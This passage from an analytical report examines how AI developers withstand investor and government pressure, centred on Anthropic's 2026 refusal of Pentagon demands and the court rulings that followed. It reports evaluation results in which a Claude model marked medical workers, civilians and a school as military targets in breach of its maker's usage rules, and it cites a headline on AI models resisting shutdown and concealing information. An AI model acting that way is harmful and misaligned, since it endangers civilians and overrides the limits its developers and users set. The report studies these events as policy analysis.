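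Employees do not always side with profit. In July 2026, staff called for attention to the pace of development in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By September, Dario Amodei was calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman agreed. The timing does not show that the letter changed either man's mind, but the letter is hard to explain if people with shares always push for speed. A letter is weaker pressure than the resignation threats of November 2023.

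### What could resist the drift

Founders' control addresses the problem in the original version of the theory. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote, so a buyer cannot take over the company by persuading thousands of small shareholders to sell. Each founder also knows her vote could decide the matter, so she can't tell herself that it makes no difference. After the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure."

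But this control does not protect against the founders' own belief that they must stay ahead. In his reading of the prospectus on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless others do. He also reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. It is hard to check whether Amodei's statement is consistent with this, because he did not define how much confidence is enough. A founder who wanted to bind himself could publish in advance which test results would trigger a pause, and let the trust decide whether they had occurred.

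A company with enough cash can ignore an impatient investor for a while. After its listing, Anthropic had about $211 billion, enough to pay for roughly two years of its average computing commitments through 2030 without any sales. But cash helps a guardian only if managers cannot claim it for something else. A company could set aside $1 billion for safety delays, which would cover the cost in the middle row of the table and take up less than half a percent of Anthropic's reserves. It could also negotiate contracts that let it postpone minimum payments when its safety committee halts a release. Suppliers would charge for this, but the protection would be in place before any dispute over a particular model.

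Anthropic already tries to reduce the financial pressure on its staff. It gives extra votes to employees who pledge shares to charity. It also matches their donations, which led to a $2 billion charge in the third quarter. Employees who have given away most of their shares have less to lose from a delay.

Anthropic also told investors that the market would reward reliable and secure AI, according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. This is plausible for failures that harm customers, such as a model deleting their files, but less convincing for harm to strangers, which customers may never notice. In the same filing, the company called the returns on its safety work unclear. About 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A guardian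 that controls releases but not budgets could do little about that share, even though it affects the quality of the evidence when a model comes up for review.

Rules that apply to every frontier developer would relieve more of the pressure than any of these measures. If rivals had to run the same eight weeks of tests, customers would have fewer alternatives. If that cut Anthropic's lost revenue from 10 percent to 2 percent, its lost profit would fall from about $880 million to $175 million. Managers could also no longer argue that a competitor would release the same capability first. However, competitors who agree to hold back products may violate antitrust law, so a common pause would probably need a government's approval.

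## Withstanding pressure from governments

A government that can approve a common pause can also push a developer towards uses of its models that the developer considers wrong or unsafe. In 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the dispute is the best evidence so far of what happens when a state wants a frontier developer to give up an ethical limit.

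### What a state can do to a developer

| Means | How it works | What can resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | A ministry will buy only if the developer drops its limits | Anyone inside the company with a decision right over the contract |
| Exclusion from procurement | Agencies, and perhaps their contractors, stop buying | Cash, other customers and the courts |
| Compulsory production order | The state orders the company to supply it | Only the courts |
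| Licences and export rules | The company needs permission to sell abroad | Mainly the courts |
| Investigations | Officials demand documents and managers' time | Good records and independent directors |
| Shares or a board seat | The state helps to choose directors | A charter that requires the guardian's consent to new voting shares |

A trust, charter or committee can protect a refusal only where the company is legally free to refuse. The company can turn down a government contract or investment, but not a valid order.

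The US government's main legal power to compel companies is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The president can use it to make companies accept orders for national defence and fill them before other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, so directors who followed trustees' instructions to disobey would risk up to a year in prison. It is unsettled whether the act could also force a developer to supply a model without its usual limits on use, or to retrain one.

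Export rules let officials put pressure on a developer without making an explicit threat. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the trained parameters of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. Under such a rule, a developer that had just refused a ministry's request would have to ask the same government for permission to serve its foreign customers.

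Investigations are harder to classify, because a guardian should welcome some of them. State attorneys general, for example, enforce the promises that protect OpenAI's mission, and they must demand documents to do so.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

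By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the military allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system kills without a person deciding that it should. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivery.

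In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put the same demand into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough because a mistake would be so grave. A more reliable model could therefore remove his objection on weapons, but his objection on surveillance would largely remain until the law changed.

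Later tests by the evaluation firm Vals AI support him on reliability. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that the firm asked models to mark military targets in computer-generated battlefield scenes and satellite photographs. Claude Opus 5.5 marked medical workers and their ambulances as targets, along with 14 different civilians in one scene. In photographs of Minab, an Iranian town where a school stands next to a military compound, it marked the school in 69 percent of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never marked it.

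In the same tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of responses to plain requests, although the company's October 2026 rules forbid customers from building targeting software with Claude. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and promised more safeguards. A company that wants its limits to hold has to write them into contracts, train its models to follow them, and test whether they do.

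### The ultimatum

Starting in December 2025, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. They exchanged draft wording, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since he would be treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

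On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence.

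Losing the Pentagon's own $200 million contract would have cost Anthropic little, since the company takes in that much about every 26 hours at its third-quarter pace. Hegseth's wider ban was far more dangerous. Taken literally, it covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services to the military and supply Anthropic's computing power. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and fears. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

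Even a threat that courts will probably reject can therefore change a company's decision. Suppose the ban would cost $3 billion if it survived, and the directors see an 80 percent chance that a court will lift it before it does much damage. The company's expected loss is still $600 million, three times the maximum value of the contract. Cash reserves help here, as they do against investors, because they let a company wait for a court to rule.

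### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | US District Court, Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
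| What that person might do to a system | Sabotage it or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

On 26 March, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. By then the United States was at war with Iran, and the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with the military's supply of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

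Lin's final ruling in August confirmed that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful retaliation. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as direct evidence that the government was punishing the company for what it had said. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

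Lin also found that the statute covers hidden sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. Its rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had done so instead. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

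The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under a more broadly worded statute. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could count as a risk under this reading. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith.

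The judges also disagreed about what uncertainty justifies. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to be careful with AI, but it applies to Claude's rivals too. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of this kind.

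On retaliation, the D.C. majority reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed. That explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from buying it for unrelated work. The government conceded in California that no statute allowed that part of his order. Lin's explanation fits the whole episode better, but the designation the D.C. Circuit reviewed covers only Pentagon systems and contracts, so it looks much more like an ordinary choice of supplier.

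### The position at the start of December 2026

Both rulings are in force. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott. The other designation still stands, so Pentagon contractors cannot use Claude to perform their contracts. It is unclear whether this rules out accounting software with Claude built in, and some firms may drop Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

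On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches nearly every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. No decision on the request had appeared by then.

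The government had also appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After that ruling, the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported no further action in California since the permanent injunction.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete.

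Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. According to press reports in April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use its Mythos model, which finds weaknesses in software. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that a newer version was available to approved cybersecurity teams in the US public sector. Organisations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed vulnerabilities in four months.

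This dependence probably protected Anthropic as much as its lawyers did. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the ban. A smaller developer with one important customer might have to give in even if it had the same charter and trustees.

### What the trust and the board did

In Lin's account of the facts, Amodei and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, represent Anthropic, and neither the Long-Term Benefit Trust nor the board appears. Refusing the Pentagon may well have been significant enough that Anthropic had to notify the trust, and the trustees may have advised Amodei privately. But no public evidence shows that they made or changed the decision, so the refusal is evidence of what Anthropic's leaders were willing to do but provides little information about the trust.

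The trust would have been badly placed to stop Amodei if he had wanted to sign. Its directors did not become a majority of the board until April, and Hegseth's three-day deadline left too little time to replace anyone.

A decision right would be faster. The charter could require the company to get the guardian's written consent before removing any use from a published list of forbidden uses, whoever the customer is. This would also help a chief executive negotiating with a government, because an official would gain less by pressuring someone who could not agree to the change alone.

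However, this arrangement would shift the pressure to the trustees. An official could investigate them, threaten their other employers, or offer them jobs. It would also strengthen the government's complaint that outsiders were claiming a veto. Designers should therefore keep the list short, and the company should promise to help any government customer change suppliers, as Amodei did.

### OpenAI's contract and Google's pledge

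OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to "safety theater".

In July, OpenAI published principles that describe its contracts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says they prohibit mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. These prohibitions cover at least as much as Anthropic was asking for, although Hegseth had ordered every contract to allow any lawful use.

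Several explanations could reconcile these facts. The limits may only repeat what the law and Pentagon policy already forbid, in which case the Pentagon gave up nothing. The contract may let the Pentagon decide whether a particular use violates the limits. Or the Pentagon may have objected less to Anthropic's limits than to its public criticism, as Lin concluded. A comparison of such contracts should cover not only the list of forbidden uses but also who interprets it, who can check what the military does, and what the supplier can do about a breach.

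Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, even though their employers compete with Anthropic. The brief is part of the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Google loosened its limits on weapons and surveillance work without any public threat from a government. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's software to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it deleted both promises from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who had negotiated for an ethics board at DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies that share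 their values should work with them to support national security.

That is a respectable reason to help an elected government. But it supports working on defence more than it supports dropping every limit on that work, and Google could have kept a narrower promise on autonomous weapons. The pledge was a company policy that managers could delete without asking anyone outside. A government that is a large enough potential customer may not need to threaten a company to get such a policy dropped. According to the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, by 2026 Google had a Pentagon contract with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

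### When the state takes a share

China's government can influence some companies through board seats that come with what it calls special management shares. In April 2021, a company owned by Chinese state bodies bought 1 percent of one of the main Chinese subsidiaries of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and builds AI models. The purchase came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, who could vote on the board's decisions and report the other directors' plans to the state. ByteDance has said that the subsidiary covers only some of its services in China.

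Legally, this is close to what Anthropic did when it gave its trust a single share with special voting rights. Such a share protects whatever purpose its holder has. The United States also used this method in June 2025, when its government took a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. That share lets the government veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

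A charter protects a company well when the state only offers to invest. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, could veto new voting shares. The protection is poor when the state demands shares in return for something the company needs, such as a licence or permission for a merger. Whoever holds the veto can still refuse, but the company may then lose the licence.

### Former officials as guardians

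A government can also have sympathetic people on a board without owning shares. Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Trump, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum. Richard Fontaine, one of Anthropic's trustees, works on national security. OpenAI's directors include Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence.

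Directors who spent their careers in government may share its assumptions, and some will hope to return. Secrecy makes this influence harder to detect. A director with a security clearance may learn of a threat that she cannot describe to the other directors, who then have to trust her judgment or ignore it.

But a board without this knowledge is easy to mislead. When an official insists that a use is lawful, someone on the company's side needs to know whether that claim rests on a statute, a court decision or an internal legal opinion that could change next month. Former officials also do not always defend the current government. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

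It is therefore better to limit the number of former officials than to exclude them. A charter could cap them at a third of the guardians, require several years between a government post and a seat, and bar anyone who recently worked for a customer from voting on that customer's contract. It could also require at least two members with security clearances who have never worked for the same agency, so that no one person controls what the others hear.

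### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's best argument is that decisions about military force belong to elected officials. Voters choose the president and Congress, who make the law and answer for wars, but nobody elected Amodei or Anthropic's trustees. A company that makes artillery shells does not choose where the army fires them. Since only a few companies can build frontier models, if they all refused the same military use, they would in effect be making law about how a country may defend itself.

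The military also has to know that its equipment will work. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's executives had proposed that the Pentagon call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the proposal was bad, because an officer facing an incoming attack cannot wait for a company to answer. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The institute objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

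Anthropic's best reply is that a government's right to decide what is lawful does not give it a right to every company's product. Engineers who know how a model fails have a duty to say so and may refuse to sell it for a job it cannot do. Anthropic announced its limits in advance, the Pentagon worked under them for about two years, and other suppliers were available when the dispute arose.

The government's claim to speak for voters is also weaker than it sounds, because Congress had not required AI suppliers to accept every lawful use. Hegseth had imposed that rule by memorandum. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide first whether a use is lawful, often in secret, so the department judges the legality of what it wants to do.

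Anthropic has the better case on whether it could refuse, though the government is more persuasive about interference once an operation is under way. The Pentagon should be able to stop buying Claude for almost any honest reason, but it should not be able to punish Anthropic's other customers for the disagreement. Even if Anthropic succeeds in defending its limits, Congress should decide how much surveillance Americans live under, not a handful of trustees. Congress could also require a person to approve lethal strikes and restrict how agencies use AI to search data about Americans. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. The voluntary White House accord is not a substitute for legislation because it deals with companies' internal controls.

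Until Congress acts, a developer and a ministry could write a contract that addresses both sides' concerns. They would agree on the forbidden uses before signing, and the company would have no say over ongoing operations. In an emergency, commanders could exceed the limits but would have to report it within, say, 30 days to a congressional committee and a security-cleared representative of the company's mission guardian. If the guardian objected, the company could end the contract with six months' notice, the same period Trump allowed for the Pentagon to stop using Claude.
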